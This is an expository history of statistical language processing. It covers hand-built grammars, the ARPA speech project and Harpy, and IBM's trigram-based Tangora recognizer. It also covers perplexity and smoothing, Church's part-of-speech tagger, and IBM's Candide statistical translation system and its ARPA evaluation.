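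Grammarians worked sentence by sentence, finding the mistake in each parse and changing a rule to fix it. If the command about the printer comes first and the grammarian adds a rule that a prepositional phrase after *print* goes with the verb, the parser gets the command about the buffer wrong. Making the rule depend on the word *printer* fixes both, until a user asks for a list of the files on the printer. As Magerman says, a change for a new sentence can undo the fix for an old one, so recent sentences in effect take precedence over earlier ones, and there is no reason to believe the process ever converges.

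Magerman also objected that nobody could repeat the process of writing a grammar by hand. Two teams that count word pairs in the same corpus get the same table, but a researcher who wanted to rebuild a grammar from scratch had no procedure to follow except, in Magerman's words, "Look at a lot of sentences."

Magerman writes in his dissertation that Ezra Black spent "the better part of a decade" perfecting a grammar he wrote at IBM, to raise its score on a standard measure of parsing accuracy. Magerman was hardly neutral, since he had trained a parser to beat Black's, but he also thanks Black there for having been right on many of the points where they disagreed. The English Resource Grammar is still growing after thirty years, which suggests that a decade was not unusual.

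### The ARPA speech project

Limiting a system to a narrow subject kept both problems in check, and from 1971 to 1976 the American military's research agency, ARPA, paid several groups to find out whether that was enough for speech. Pierce had complained of accuracy figures that held only under particular conditions, and the scientists who planned the project fixed the conditions in advance. The system had to accept connected speech, without pauses between words, and the specification included "highly artificial syntax", so everyone expected a restrictive grammar. The project measured success by semantic error, the share of spoken questions that the system turned into the wrong database query. A misrecognized word didn't count as an error if the query was still correct.

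| Goal, 1971 | Harpy, 1976 |
|---|---|
| Many cooperative speakers | 184 sentences from three men and two women |
| Quiet room, good microphone, slight tuning to each speaker | Computer terminal room, close-talking microphone, 20 training sentences per speaker |
| 1,000 words, constrained task | 1,011 words, questions to a document-retrieval system |
| Under 10 percent semantic error | 5 percent |
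| About 300 million computer instructions per second of speech | 28 million |

Harpy came from Carnegie Mellon University, where Bruce Lowerre built it as a doctoral student, and it was the only system that clearly met the goals. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, gives its word error rate as 3 percent and calls the project one of the few cases in AI research of a five-year prediction that came true on time and within budget. Jelinek, in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, was drier about it: the project "was declared a success because it 'met its goals.'" IBM had sent observers but did not compete. (Jelinek also remembered the test sentences as coming from a "Resource Management" grammar about ships. That is the name of a later naval task. Reddy's account from the time has Harpy answering questions about documents.)

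Harpy started from an ordinary hand-built context-free grammar and turned it into one finite network before anybody spoke to it. For the original five-word grammar the result would be

```
               ┌→ dog ─┐      ┌→ sleeps ─────────────────┐
START → the ───┤       ├──────┤                          ├→ END
               └→ cat ─┘      └→ sees → the ─┬→ dog ─┬───┘

└→ cat ─┘
```

The grammar has exactly six sentences, one for each path from START to END. Chomsky proved that no network of this kind can exactly represent a grammar that nests *if* and *either* without limit, but people can question a document database without nesting clauses. Next, a program replaced each word with a graph of its possible pronunciations and applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet. The finished network for the 1,011-word task had about 15,000 nodes, one for each speech sound at each place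 where it could occur, and took 13 hours to compile on the university's computer.

Harpy recognized a sentence by searching for the path that best matched the recording. It used beam search, which meant taking the sounds in order, scoring the nodes that could come next, and dropping every path whose score fell too far below the best one. It examined only about 3 percent of the nodes, but kept enough competing paths that one badly pronounced word did not eliminate the correct sentence.

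The compiler merged parts of the network to save space, which could lose some of the grammar's restrictions. In the drawing above, the words *the*, *dog* and *cat* appear twice, once for the subject and once for the object. Merging the copies would save three nodes, but it would also let the path loop back, permitting the sentence *the dog sees the dog sees the cat*, as the bigram model did.

Hearsay-II, a second Carnegie Mellon system, used the same 1,011 words with two grammars and made fewer errors with the stricter one. That grammar, the same as Harpy's, allowed about 33 possible next words on average, and semantic error was 9 percent. The looser grammar allowed 46, and the error was 26 percent. BBN's system, which used one of Woods's transition networks for questions about travel planning, allowed 196 and got 56 percent of its sentences wrong. That comparison is rougher, because the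 speakers and the subject were different too. A fourth system, at the System Development Corporation, failed on 76 percent. The Stanford Research Institute's system ran only with a simulated recogniser, never on real speech, although *Speech Understanding Research* (Paxton, Hendrix and colleagues, 1976) records $307,710 in contracts for the project's final year and eight contributors.

Reddy reported that Harpy had a word error rate of 2 percent on strings of spoken digits. The rate rose to 7 percent with 20 speakers and no tuning to each voice, and to as much as 11 percent over the telephone. He conceded that the method needed a lot of memory and would not extend easily to vocabularies above 10,000 words or to more complex syntax, though his group was already storing the network on disk and didn't regard the limit as final.

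Lowerre took the idea of a single network for Harpy from Dragon, James Baker's earlier system at Carnegie Mellon, but his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), describes leaving out the probabilities that Dragon attached to each step. Before processing any speech, Harpy therefore treated all the sentences its grammar permitted as equally likely and all others as impossible. If someone asked for a document in words the grammar didn't include, Harpy could only return a sentence that the grammar did include. Adding the new wording meant writing another rule and recompiling the network.

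## 1972–1987: IBM replaces the grammar with trigram counts

IBM started a speech recognition group in early 1972 because it worried that customers would soon have all the computing power they needed, and somebody had suggested that speech recognition would use up a great deal more. Jelinek, who took over the group that summer, came from information theory, the field Shannon had founded, and so did his colleague Lalit Bahl. Management assumed that the work would also need linguists and lent the group three of them. By the early 1980s the group's model of English was a table of three-word counts, and the linguists had gone back to their own department. (A joke about firing linguists later became attached to Jelinek's name.)

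### The noisy channel

In information theory, a message sent through a noisy channel arrives distorted, and the receiver has to work out which message most probably produced the signal. The IBM group described dictation in the same way. A speaker has a string of words W in mind, the voice and microphone turn it into a sound signal A, and the recogniser has to recover W from A. It should choose the string with the highest P(W | A), the probability of the words given the sound.

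Nobody can estimate this probability by counting, since every recording is new. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, breaks it into parts that people can estimate:

```
P(W | A)  =  P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A)
```

P(A) is the probability of the recording itself. It is the same for every candidate string, so it has no effect on which one wins, and the recogniser can ignore it:

```
best W  =  the W with the highest  P(A | W) × P(W)
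```

The first factor is the probability that someone saying these words would produce this sound. The second is the probability that anyone would say these words. Suppose a recording fits *I will be bassoon dish* twice as well as *I will be back soonish*, but people are a thousand times as likely to say the latter. The product of the two factors is then 500 times as high for *I will be back soonish*.

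IBM called the model for the first factor the acoustic model and the model for the second the language model, names still in use. Harpy's network, which treated all its permitted sentences as equally likely, was in effect a crude language model. IBM later applied the same formula to translation, with a French sentence in place of the sound.

### Hidden Markov models and Dragon

The first factor requires a model of how words turn into sound. IBM's equipment reduced a recording to one symbol per hundredth of a second, chosen from an alphabet of 200 typical sounds that a program had extracted from sample speech. No one says a word exactly the same way twice, so the model of a word has to give some probability to many different strings of symbols.

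A hidden Markov model does this with a finite-state device that has a probability on every move. At each step the device is in one state, emits a symbol according to that state's probabilities, and then stays or moves on. The recording contains only the symbols, and the states stay hidden. Take an invented word with two states and two symbols, *a* and *b*. State 1 emits *a* nine times in ten and state 2 emits *b* nine times in ten. After each symbol the device stays in its state half the time. Otherwise it moves from state 1 to state 2, or from state 2 to the end of the word. Two paths could have produced the recording *a a b*:

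```
states 1, 1, 2    symbols 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9    moves ½ × ½ × ½    =  0.091
states 1, 2, 2    symbols 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9    moves ½ × ½ × ½    =  0.010

P(A | W)           =  0.101
```

The recording *b a a* has a probability of 0.00125 under the same model, 81 times lower. Because the device can stay in a state, the model also covers slow and fast pronunciations of the word.

Leonard Baum and his colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Princeton published the theory in the late 1960s, including a procedure for setting the probabilities. The procedure starts from rough values and repeatedly adjusts them to make recordings of known words more probable. Rabiner, one of the Bell Labs researchers who later spread the method, writes in his memoir *First-Hand* that James Baker learned of it by reading Baum's papers as a student at Carnegie Mellon.

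*Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Baker, 1975) describes Dragon, which combined the grammar, the pronunciations and the sounds in one large hidden Markov model. For each state at each moment, Dragon multiplied the best score of every possible previous state by the probabilities of the move and of the sound, and kept only the highest result. What happens after a state depends only on that state, so a lower-scoring path into it could never overtake the best one and was safe to drop. Harpy's beam search was faster but could discard the right path.

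Baker tested a simplified version of Dragon on 102 spoken sentences from five tasks, each with its own grammar and a vocabulary of 24 to 194 words. It got 49 percent of the sentences and 83 percent of the words right. By Baker's formula, the largest network needed almost three minutes of computing for each second of speech. Jelinek calls Dragon clearly the best of the recognisers built around the ARPA project. That judgement is easier to defend for Dragon's design than for its scores, since Harpy made far fewer errors with a vocabulary five times as large.

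Baker worked in IBM's speech group from 1974 to 1979, according to the Saras Institute. Rabiner credits him with introducing hidden Markov models there, although Baker's thesis already lists IBM's system among the few with explicit statistical models and describes how it searched for the most probable word sequence. Few people outside Carnegie Mellon and IBM used the method until a series of lectures at Baum's institute in 1980. By the early 1990s it was the standard way to build a speech recogniser.

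Modeling each word separately would require several recordings of every word from every user, which is impractical for thousands of words. IBM therefore built word models out of smaller models of phones, the individual speech sounds. *Table*, for example, is the sequence T, EI, B, L. Once a user had said each of about 50 phones a few times, the system could model any word for that user. Someone with phonetic training still had to write down the phones of each word.

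Bahl, Brown and colleagues (1988), in *Acoustic Markov Models*, removed that step too. They complained that such expert knowledge was subjective, hard to extract and prone to error. They replaced phones with the 200 sound symbols, and a program worked out each word's sequence of symbols from recordings by several speakers. In a test with eight other speakers, the word error rate fell from 3.5 to 2.5 percent.

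### The New Raleigh grammar and perplexity

The group began with a language it had invented, defined by the New Raleigh grammar, a finite-state network with a list of words on each arrow. A program generated sentences by starting at the first state and repeatedly picking a random arrow and a random word from its list until it reached the end. The sentences had the structure of English but seldom made sense, as in *Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol*. Native speakers of American English read them aloud in a soundproof room. Because the group had set every probability in the network, it knew P(W) exactly and could concentrate on the sound.

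The group also wanted to compare the difficulty of its task with other people's. The ARPA project used the branching factor, the average number of words that could come next, but Jelinek calls this a false measure. If a grammar allows only two-word sentences in which the first word is always *show* and the second is any of 100 nouns, the branching factor is the average of 1 and 100, or 50.5. But the recogniser only has to pick one sentence out of 100, which is as hard as choosing among 10 words twice.

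IBM named this figure of 10 the perplexity. It is a measure of how uncertain a language model is about each next word, and lower is better. To compute it for a text, divide 1 by the probability the model gives to the text and take the Nth root, where N is the number of predictions:

```
perplexity  =  (1 / P(text)) ^ (1/N)
```

Perplexity equals 2 raised to the power of the average number of bits per word, so it is Shannon's entropy in another form. The raw bigram model of the five-word corpus gave *the dog sees the cat* a probability of 1/25. It made six predictions, five words and the END marker, so the perplexity is the sixth root of 25, about 1.7. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 1.7 equally likely words.

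In 1977 Jelinek and colleagues compared three tasks in this way. The second has the same 1,011-word vocabulary as Harpy's.

| Task | Vocabulary | Branching factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Raleigh grammar | 250 | 7.32 | 7.74 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 1,011 | 35 | 6.41 |
| Text of laser patents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 21.11 |

The Carnegie Mellon task was nearly five times as hard as IBM's by branching factor but slightly easier by perplexity. (Jelinek later remembered the ARPA task as having a perplexity of 2, which doesn't match this table.) The last row shows why branching factor was no use for real text, where almost any word can follow any other. Perplexity doesn't account for how words sound, though. Choosing among ten equally likely words is harder if they rhyme, but the perplexity is 10 either way.

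### Laser patents and "a little grammar"

The group settled on the laser patents after a long search. It wanted natural English sentences with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, about as much as its recogniser could handle, and in the 1970s there was little English text that a computer could read. Brown and Mercer (2013), two members of the group, describe the candidates in their talk *Oh, yes, everything's right on schedule, Fred*. IBM's manuals were available, but they used too many different words, and Mercer felt that most of them would be hard to pass off as English. The Voice of America broadcast in Basic English, which supposedly had 850 words, but that count left out inflected forms, names, and any word its promoters thought everyone knew. Two typists then copied out about a million words of children's books, including *Tom Sawyer* and the Hardy Boys, but the vocabulary was again too large.

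Fred Damerau, one of the borrowed linguists, knew that the US patent office had its laser patents in computer-readable form. Their subject was so narrow that the group could collect about 1.5 million words of sentences that used only 1,000 different words. The first recognition results on this text came in 1976, according to *Up from trigrams!* (Jelinek, 1991). People read the sentences aloud without pausing between words, and the test included only sentences made up entirely of the 1,000 most frequent words. Bahl and colleagues later reported cutting the word error rate on this material from 33.1 to 8.9 percent, with a perplexity of 24.1. Harpy's 3 percent was lower, but its speakers had to stay within a grammar.

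For real text nobody knew P(W), so the group had to estimate it. Jelinek recalls thinking that the right approach should involve English grammar. Stan Petrick, another of the linguists, told him, "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar." Petrick never did, and the phrase became a running joke in the group. Judging by the grammars that people did write, even a finished one would probably have failed on most of the sentences.

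John Cocke, a celebrated IBM computer designer who spent his days wandering from office to office talking to people, suggested trigrams. For *the dog sees the cat*, the trigram approximation is

```
P(W)  ≈  P(the | START) × P(dog | START the) × P(sees | the dog)
         × P(the | dog sees) × P(cat | sees the) × P(END | the cat)
```

Jelinek's memoir links this decision to the group's later work on office letters, around 1978. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Language Modelling* date the use of trigrams in large-vocabulary recognition to the mid-1970s, which would fit the laser patents. In either case, the group used trigrams as a practical substitute for a grammar it still thought it should have.

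### Filling in the zeros

A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a billion trigrams. A corpus of 1.5 million words can contain at most 1.5 million of them, or 0.15 percent. If a speaker says a trigram that isn't in the corpus, its count is zero, so P(W) is zero for the whole sentence, and so is the product P(A | W) × P(W). Chen and Goodman (1998), in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, point out that the recogniser will then make an error however clear the sound is.

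The simplest form of smoothing is to add one to every count, but this treats all unseen pairs alike. Chen and Goodman give the example of a corpus in which neither *burnish the* nor *burnish thou* occurs. Adding one makes the two equally probable, although *the* is a far more common word. Jelinek and Mercer's solution, linear interpolation, mixes the trigram frequency with the frequencies of the pair and of the single word:

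```
P(w3 | w1 w2)  =  λ3 × f(w3 | w1 w2)  +  λ2 × f(w3 | w2)  +  λ1 × f(w3)
```

Here *f* is a frequency in the corpus, and the three weights λ (lambda) add up to 1. The last term is above zero for any word in the corpus, even if the trigram and the pair are both missing from it.

A version with only two terms fixes the five-word model, which gave the grammatical sentence *the cat sleeps* a probability of 0. It gives the bigram probability a weight of 0.7 and the single-word probability 0.3. The corpus has 16 tokens, counting each END as one, and *sleeps* appears once.

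```
START→the     0.7 × 1     +  0.3 × 5/16   =  0.794
the→cat       0.7 × 2/5   +  0.3 × 2/16   =  0.318
cat→sleeps    0.7 × 0     +  0.3 × 1/16   =  0.019
sleeps→END    0.7 × 1     +  0.3 × 3/16   =  0.756
                              product     ≈  0.0036
```

The perplexity of *the cat sleeps* falls from infinity under the raw counts to about 4.1, but that of *the dog sees the cat* rises from 1.7 to 2.1. Unlike a grammar, the model still gives the fragment *the dog* a probability of 0.11, thirty times that of the sentence *the cat sleeps*. It also makes *the* five times as likely as *sleeps* after *cat*, because neither *cat the* nor *cat sleeps* is in the corpus and *the* is the more common word.

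The weights cannot be estimated from the same text as the counts, because putting all the weight on the longest sequences always predicts that text best, and unseen sequences would again get zero probability. Jelinek and Mercer therefore counted on one part of the corpus, chose the weights that best predicted another part, and then rotated the parts. They also let the weights differ between contexts. If a pair of words has occurred thousands of times, its trigram frequencies predict the next word reliably and should get a high weight. If the pair has occurred only once, the shorter contexts should count for more.

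Slava Katz, also at IBM, described what became known as back-off in *Estimation of Probabilities from Sparse Data for the Language Model Component* (1987). The method slightly lowers the counts of sequences that occur only a few times and divides the freed probability among sequences that never occur, using the shorter context to set their shares. Interpolation always mixes all three frequencies, but back-off uses the shorter context only when the longer sequence is missing.

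Good and Turing's method gives unseen sequences a share of the probability equal to the share of the corpus made up of sequences seen exactly once. Six of the 16 word pairs in the five-word corpus occur once, so pairs that never occur would get 6/16 of the total probability. This share is large because the corpus is so small. Katz left counts above about five unchanged because he considered them reliable.

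Katz compared back-off with interpolation and a third IBM method. He took the counts from about 750,000 words of office correspondence and tested each method on 100 sentences.

| Model | Interpolation | Third method | Back-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram | 118 | 119 | 117 |
| Trigram | 89 | 91 | 88 |

The smoothing method changed perplexity by at most three points, while the extra word of context changed it by nearly thirty. Katz concluded that his method was at least as good as the others and much easier to use. Chen and Goodman later found that interpolation did better on small corpora and back-off on large ones. A method by Kneser and Ney eventually outperformed both. Katz also found that throwing away every sequence that occurred only once did no harm, and this made the model small enough for a personal computer.

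### Depositions, Braille and bear hunting

Smoothing makes better use of a given corpus, but a larger corpus has fewer gaps to fill. Brown and Mercer list what the group found once it was no longer tied to 1,000 words:

| Source | Words |
|---|---|
| Letters of Richard Garwin, a physicist who worked on the hydrogen bomb | about 2 million |
| Associated Press newswire, from Brown's former employer | 20 million |
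| Novels and magazines from the American Printing House for the Blind | 60 million |
| Legal depositions from a lawsuit against IBM | about 100 million |

An oil company also offered its files but was worried about handing over complete documents, so it agreed to supply a sorted list of every 11-word snippet in them and let IBM compress the data however it liked. Because almost all the snippets were unique, the group could put the documents back together, which compressed the list by a factor of 11.

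The depositions came from an antitrust suit that the US Justice Department brought against IBM in 1969 and dropped 13 years later. IBM had employed hundreds of people in White Plains, New York, to type every deposition onto punched cards. Cocke judged a corpus's breadth by whether it contained three words, two of which were *hacksaw* and *pickle*, and only the depositions passed. The trigram counts therefore also depended on years of human labour, but the work was clerical, and IBM had already paid for it because of the lawsuit.

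The group also wrote a program that corrected sloppy typing, using a language model estimated from the English proceedings of the Canadian parliament. During a demonstration for IBM executives, a colleague named Dan Prener typed gibberish, and the program produced "Politics costs Canada more than bear hunting." His typing carried almost no information, so nearly everything in that sentence came from the language model's counts.

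### Tangora

Around 1978 the group turned to IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and promised management a real-time recogniser by 1984. Jelinek says they kept the promise. They named the system Tangora after Albert Tangora, who typed 147 words a minute for an hour in 1923. Unlike ARPA's systems, Tangora required speakers to pause after every word, which made the task easier because the recogniser did not have to find the boundaries between words.

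*Experiments with the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer* (Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues, 1987) describes two versions of the system with different vocabularies. Both ran on an IBM personal computer with added signal-processing cards. Each new user first read 100 sentences aloud, which took about 20 minutes. The script contained only 700 different words, but this was enough for either vocabulary because the system trained models of phones.

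| | Smaller Tangora | Larger Tangora |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 5,000 words | 20,000 words |
| Share of the words in office documents that the vocabulary includes | 92.5% | 97.6% |
| Perplexity of the test sentences | 160 | 250 |
| Word error rate | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Computing time per second of speech | 0.84 seconds | 0.94 seconds |

The test sentences came from documents by IBM employees whose writing was not in the corpus. Seven members of the speech group, six men and one woman, read them aloud. Tangora correctly transcribed *Twenty two people are too many to speak to*. The words *two*, *too* and *to* sound the same, so P(A | W) does not distinguish them, and the trigram counts alone produced the right spellings.

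These error rates exclude a common source of mistakes, words missing from the vocabulary, because every word in each test was in the system's vocabulary. When Averbuch and colleagues ran the smaller Tangora on the sentences meant for the larger one, 6.2 percent of the words were missing from its vocabulary and the error rate was 10.2 percent. A missing word also caused errors in its neighbours, since a wrong word leads to wrong trigram probabilities for the next two. In ordinary dictation the larger Tangora would have lacked 2.4 percent of the words, which would put its error rate at nearly 8 percent or more. Users could spell out a missing word aloud or add it to the vocabulary.

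None of these tests compared trigrams with a hand-built grammar on the same recordings, and Harpy accepted continuous speech while Tangora did not. But the counts let an IBM employee dictate any sentence made of the 20,000 words, even if no one had anticipated its structure. Smoothing gave new word sequences a low probability instead of ruling them out.

Jelinek writes that the group found its n-gram model crude and was "sure" that an appropriate grammatical approach would be better. The group had hoped to improve predictions by using the parts of speech of the preceding words, but this did not help.

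## 1988–1994: Counting reaches tagging and translation

Parts of speech had not helped IBM predict the next word, but counting turned out to be a good way to identify them. Labelling each word with its part of speech is called tagging. Many English words can be more than one part of speech. *Table* is a noun in *the table is ready* and a verb in *he will table the motion*. A program that parses or translates text often has to know which is meant, as does one that reads text aloud, since the noun *wind* and the verb *wind* have different vowels. According to Marcus, most people in natural language processing in the early 1980s thought tagging was completely intractable.

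### Two counts for every word

Jelinek credits Bahl and Mercer with a statistical tagger in 1976, and a group at Lancaster in England had another by 1983. Church (1988), in *A Stochastic Parts Program and Noun Phrase Parser for Unrestricted Text*, described a third, which he wrote at Bell Labs without knowledge of the Lancaster work. It multiplies two quantities for each word and chooses the sequence of tags with the highest product over the whole sentence:

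```
score of a tag  =  P(tag | word)  ×  P(tag | next two tags)
```

Church estimated both from the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English that people had tagged by hand over many years. The corpus is named after Brown University, not IBM's Peter Brown. Church's example is *I see a bird*.

| Word | Usual tag | Other tag |
|---|---|---|
| I | pronoun, 5,837 times | proper noun, once |
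| see | verb, 771 times | interjection, once |
| a | article, 23,013 times | French preposition, 6 times |
| bird | noun, 26 times | none |

The first quantity, the probability that *see* is a verb, is 771/772 from this table. For the second, Church counted sequences of tags. An article followed by a noun occurs 53,091 times in the corpus. A verb precedes that pair 3,412 times and a noun 629 times, so the probability of a verb in this position is 3,412/53,091, or 0.064, and the probability of a noun is about 0.01. The score for *see* as a verb is therefore 771/772 × 0.064, or about 0.064.

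Three of the words have two possible tags, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 8 sequences to compare. The two quantities sometimes point to different tags. By Church's scores, a preposition is about twice as likely as an article before a noun that ends the sentence, but *a* is an article more than 3,800 times as often as it is a French preposition, so the article scores higher overall. The best sequence (pronoun, verb, article, noun) scores about 570,000 times as high as the second-best, in which *I* is a proper noun. The program works backwards from the last word and drops sequences that can no longer be the best, much as Dragon did with sounds, so the time it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the sentence.

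As with Abney's *John saw Mary*, a hand-built grammar can misread *I see a bird* as a noun phrase. Church's dictionary listed *I*, *see* and *a* as nouns too (*see* as in *the Holy See*), so a grammar that accepts *city school committee meeting* as a string of four nouns also accepts *I see a bird* as one.

### Tagging rules and their replacement

Earlier parsers chose tags with hand-written rules. Fidditch, a large parser of the 1980s, had a rule that a word such as *out*, which can be a noun or a preposition, is not a noun if the next word can begin a noun phrase. Church found the same pattern in the Brown Corpus, which has 43,924 cases of a preposition before a determiner such as *the* and 1,135 cases of a noun before one. He thought that counts could replace most of Fidditch's tagging rules, which he called "extremely tedious to program, test and debug."

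Church reported that his program tagged 95 to 99 percent of words correctly, depending on the definition of "correct". It made two errors in a sample news story of about 400 words, including tagging *close* as a noun in *a source close to McKay*. The Lancaster tagger, which used pairs of tags and some hand-made adjustments for important triples, got 96.7 percent. Church gave no accuracy figure for Fidditch's rules, so his argument against them was about labour. By 1994, Marcus could list several methods that got between 95 and 97.5 percent.

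These percentages make the taggers look somewhat better than they are. Newswire sentences average 23 words, and if a program tags 97 percent of words correctly and its errors are independent, about half of all sentences of that length contain at least one error. Marcus adds that many of the errors do little harm, because they confuse one kind of noun or verb with another.

Church accepted Chomsky's proof against finite-state models but found that distant words seldom matter for tagging. His measurements suggest that this is because the word itself nearly determines its tag, so context is needed only for the remaining cases. On average, knowing the word leaves about 0.25 bits of uncertainty about its tag, while knowing the next two tags leaves about 2 bits.

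Linguistic knowledge still entered the program through the hand-tagged corpus and a dictionary. *Cans* occurs five times in the Brown Corpus, always as a noun. The dictionary also allowed a verb, so Church added one to each count and gave the verb a probability of 1/7. About half of the different words in the corpus occur only once, and Marcus estimates that a tagger with no special treatment for unknown words might get only 70 or 80 percent right on new text. Researchers had also tried estimating the probabilities from untagged text, using the procedure IBM used for sounds, but this worked less well than counting hand-assigned tags.

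But labelling text was easier to plan than writing rules. Church also built a program that marks simple noun phrases, such as *a former top aide*, using the probability that a phrase begins or ends between two given part-of-speech tags. One person prepared its 40,000 words of examples in about a week, and the program missed five of the 243 brackets in the news story Church used as a test.

### Learning French words from parliament

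In 1987 IBM's speech group began to work on translation. Jelinek remembers that he and Mercer chose the subject on their walks after lunch, and that they also considered the stock market. Brown and Mercer remember starting without telling Jelinek, while he was on holiday at Cape Cod. Nobody in the group spoke French, but it had the text it needed in Hansard, the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which Canadian law requires in both English and French. Cocke had learned about Hansard from a man he talked to on a plane.

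They reused the noisy-channel formula, with F for the French sentence and E for the English one:

```
best E  =  the E with the highest  P(F | E) × P(E)
```

The formula treats every French sentence as if it began as an English one. This divides the work usefully, even though the program translates in the other direction, from French into English. The translation model, P(F | E), only has to connect the right words, and the language model, P(E), scores how likely the result is as English.

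Counting alone was enough to estimate P(E), as in Tangora. P(F | E) is harder because Hansard shows which sentences correspond but not which words do. The group's method, which needs no dictionary, goes through these steps:

1. Assume that every French word is an equally likely translation of every English word.
2. In each sentence pair, share out one point for each French word among the English words of the paired sentence, in proportion to the current probabilities.
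3. Add up the points over all pairs and divide by each English word's total. This gives new probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing much.

Two pairs, *the dog* with *le chien* and *the cat* with *le chat*, are enough to show the effect.

| Round | *the* → *le* | *the* → *chien* | *dog* → *le* | *dog* → *chien* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
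| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

In the first round every point splits evenly, so *the* gets half a point for *le* from each pair but only one half-point for *chien*. This makes *chien* a more probable translation of *dog* than of *the*, so *dog* gets two thirds of the point for *chien* in the second round. *The* now gets less of that point, which makes *le* more probable as its translation, and further rounds push the probabilities of both correct pairings towards 1. Baum's procedure for hidden Markov models works on the same principle, with hidden states in place of hidden word pairings.

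Word-pair probabilities alone can't account for how real sentences are translated. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) added a probability for the number of French words each English word produces, which they called its fertility, and a probability for each change of position. In their example, *John does beat the dog* becomes *Le chien est battu par Jean*. *Beat* produces two words, *est battu*, and *does* produces none. In the model, *par* comes from an invisible extra word in the English sentence.

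They trained this model on 40,000 sentence pairs, using the 9,000 most common words of each language, which left about 81 million probabilities to estimate. The model gave *le* a probability of 0.61 as the translation of *the*, and *la* 0.18. It divided *not* almost equally between *pas* and *ne* and gave it a 0.76 probability of producing two French words, since French negation normally uses both. For *hear*, the most probable translation was *bravo*, at 0.99, because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" to show approval and French-speaking members shout "Bravo!" The usual dictionary translation, *entendre*, had a probability of only 0.005. The model had learned a pattern that was real in Hansard but would be useless in most other text.

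### Choosing the English sentence

Suppose the French sentence is *le chien voit le chat* and the translation model looks only at which words occur, not where. Any two English sentences made of the same words then have the same P(F | E), and the language model has to choose between them. The smoothed bigram model of the five-word corpus gives these probabilities:

| Candidate | P(E) |
|---|---|
| the dog sees the cat | 0.0105 |
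| the dog the cat sees | 0.00025 |

The first candidate scores about 43 times higher, because in the corpus *the* never follows *dog* and no sentence ends in *sees*. But the same model gives *the cat sees the dog* a probability of 0.0107, slightly higher than that of the correct translation. That sentence is equally fluent but reverses the meaning. Only the probabilities for changes of position count against it, because they make it unlikely that *chien* and *chat* have swapped places.

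The group tested the language model separately by splitting English sentences into words and using a trigram model to find the most probable order. Of 38 sentences with ten words or fewer, the model restored 24 exactly, and eight others had a different order but the same meaning. Among the failures, *In our organization research has two missions* became *In our missions research organization has two*. Brown and colleagues expected worse results on longer sentences because the number of possible orders grows so quickly.

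### The COLING review

The group's first paper on translation included an early version of this test. The group submitted it to COLING, an international computational linguistics conference held in Budapest in 1988. An anonymous reviewer replied on 1 March that the statistical approach, which the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949, had been recognised as mistaken by 1950. The reviewer added, "The crude force of computers is not science," and judged the paper beyond the scope of the conference.

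Jelinek, who published the review in 2009, called it a rejection. Brown said in 2013 that COLING had accepted the paper for presentation anyway. The proceedings support his account, since *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988) appears on pages 71 to 76 of the first volume. Brown also joked that the reviewer should have written about "the force of crude computers", because the machines of 1950 could hold between 20 and 2,000 numbers.

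The reviewer had grounds for doubt. The 1988 paper contained no translations from French, and the group itself called it somewhat speculative. It presented the word-order experiment and word lists learned from Hansard, which paired *lait* with *milk* but also *bravo* with an exclamation mark.

In its 1990 paper, the group reported translations of 73 new sentences from Hansard, made with a bigram language model and an English vocabulary restricted to 1,000 words. Four matched the official translation exactly, 18 had the same meaning in other words, and 13 were legitimate translations with a somewhat different meaning. The group counted these 35, or 48 percent, as successes. Another 27 were ungrammatical, such as *You need of the whole benefits available*. Correcting all the output by hand took 776 keystrokes, while typing the official translations from scratch would have taken 1,916.

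### Fluency and adequacy

IBM's head of computer science regarded translation as a luxury, and the group feared for its budget until it received a three-year contract from ARPA, which had also funded Harpy. ARPA also funded two other translation projects and tested all three every year. By then IBM had named its system Candide, after the first novel that Brown and Mercer read in a two-week French course.

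ARPA's first machine translation tests, in 1992, relied on panels of professional translators. These panels were hard to assemble and seldom agreed, according to *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994). The organisers then switched to judges who needed to know only English. *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) describes the 1993 round, in which eleven native speakers of American English rated translations of 22 French articles, mostly about company mergers. They gave three kinds of rating, and none of them saw two translations of the same article.

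Evaluators rated each sentence's fluency from one to five for how well formed it was, without comparing it to a correct translation. For adequacy, they read an expert translation divided into fragments of 5 to 20 words and rated from one to five how much of each fragment's meaning appeared in the machine's version. They also answered comprehension questions about the articles. The benchmark was Systran, a commercial system with hand-written rules that some considered the best in the world. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) reports the fluency and adequacy scores for both years, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

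| | Candide, 1992 | Systran, 1992 | Candide, 1993 | Systran, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.580 | 0.540 |
| Adequacy | 0.575 | 0.686 | 0.670 | 0.743 |

Candide produced better English than Systran in both years, but its translations conveyed less of the French text's meaning. It also scored lower on the 1993 comprehension questions, with 0.729 against Systran's 0.813.

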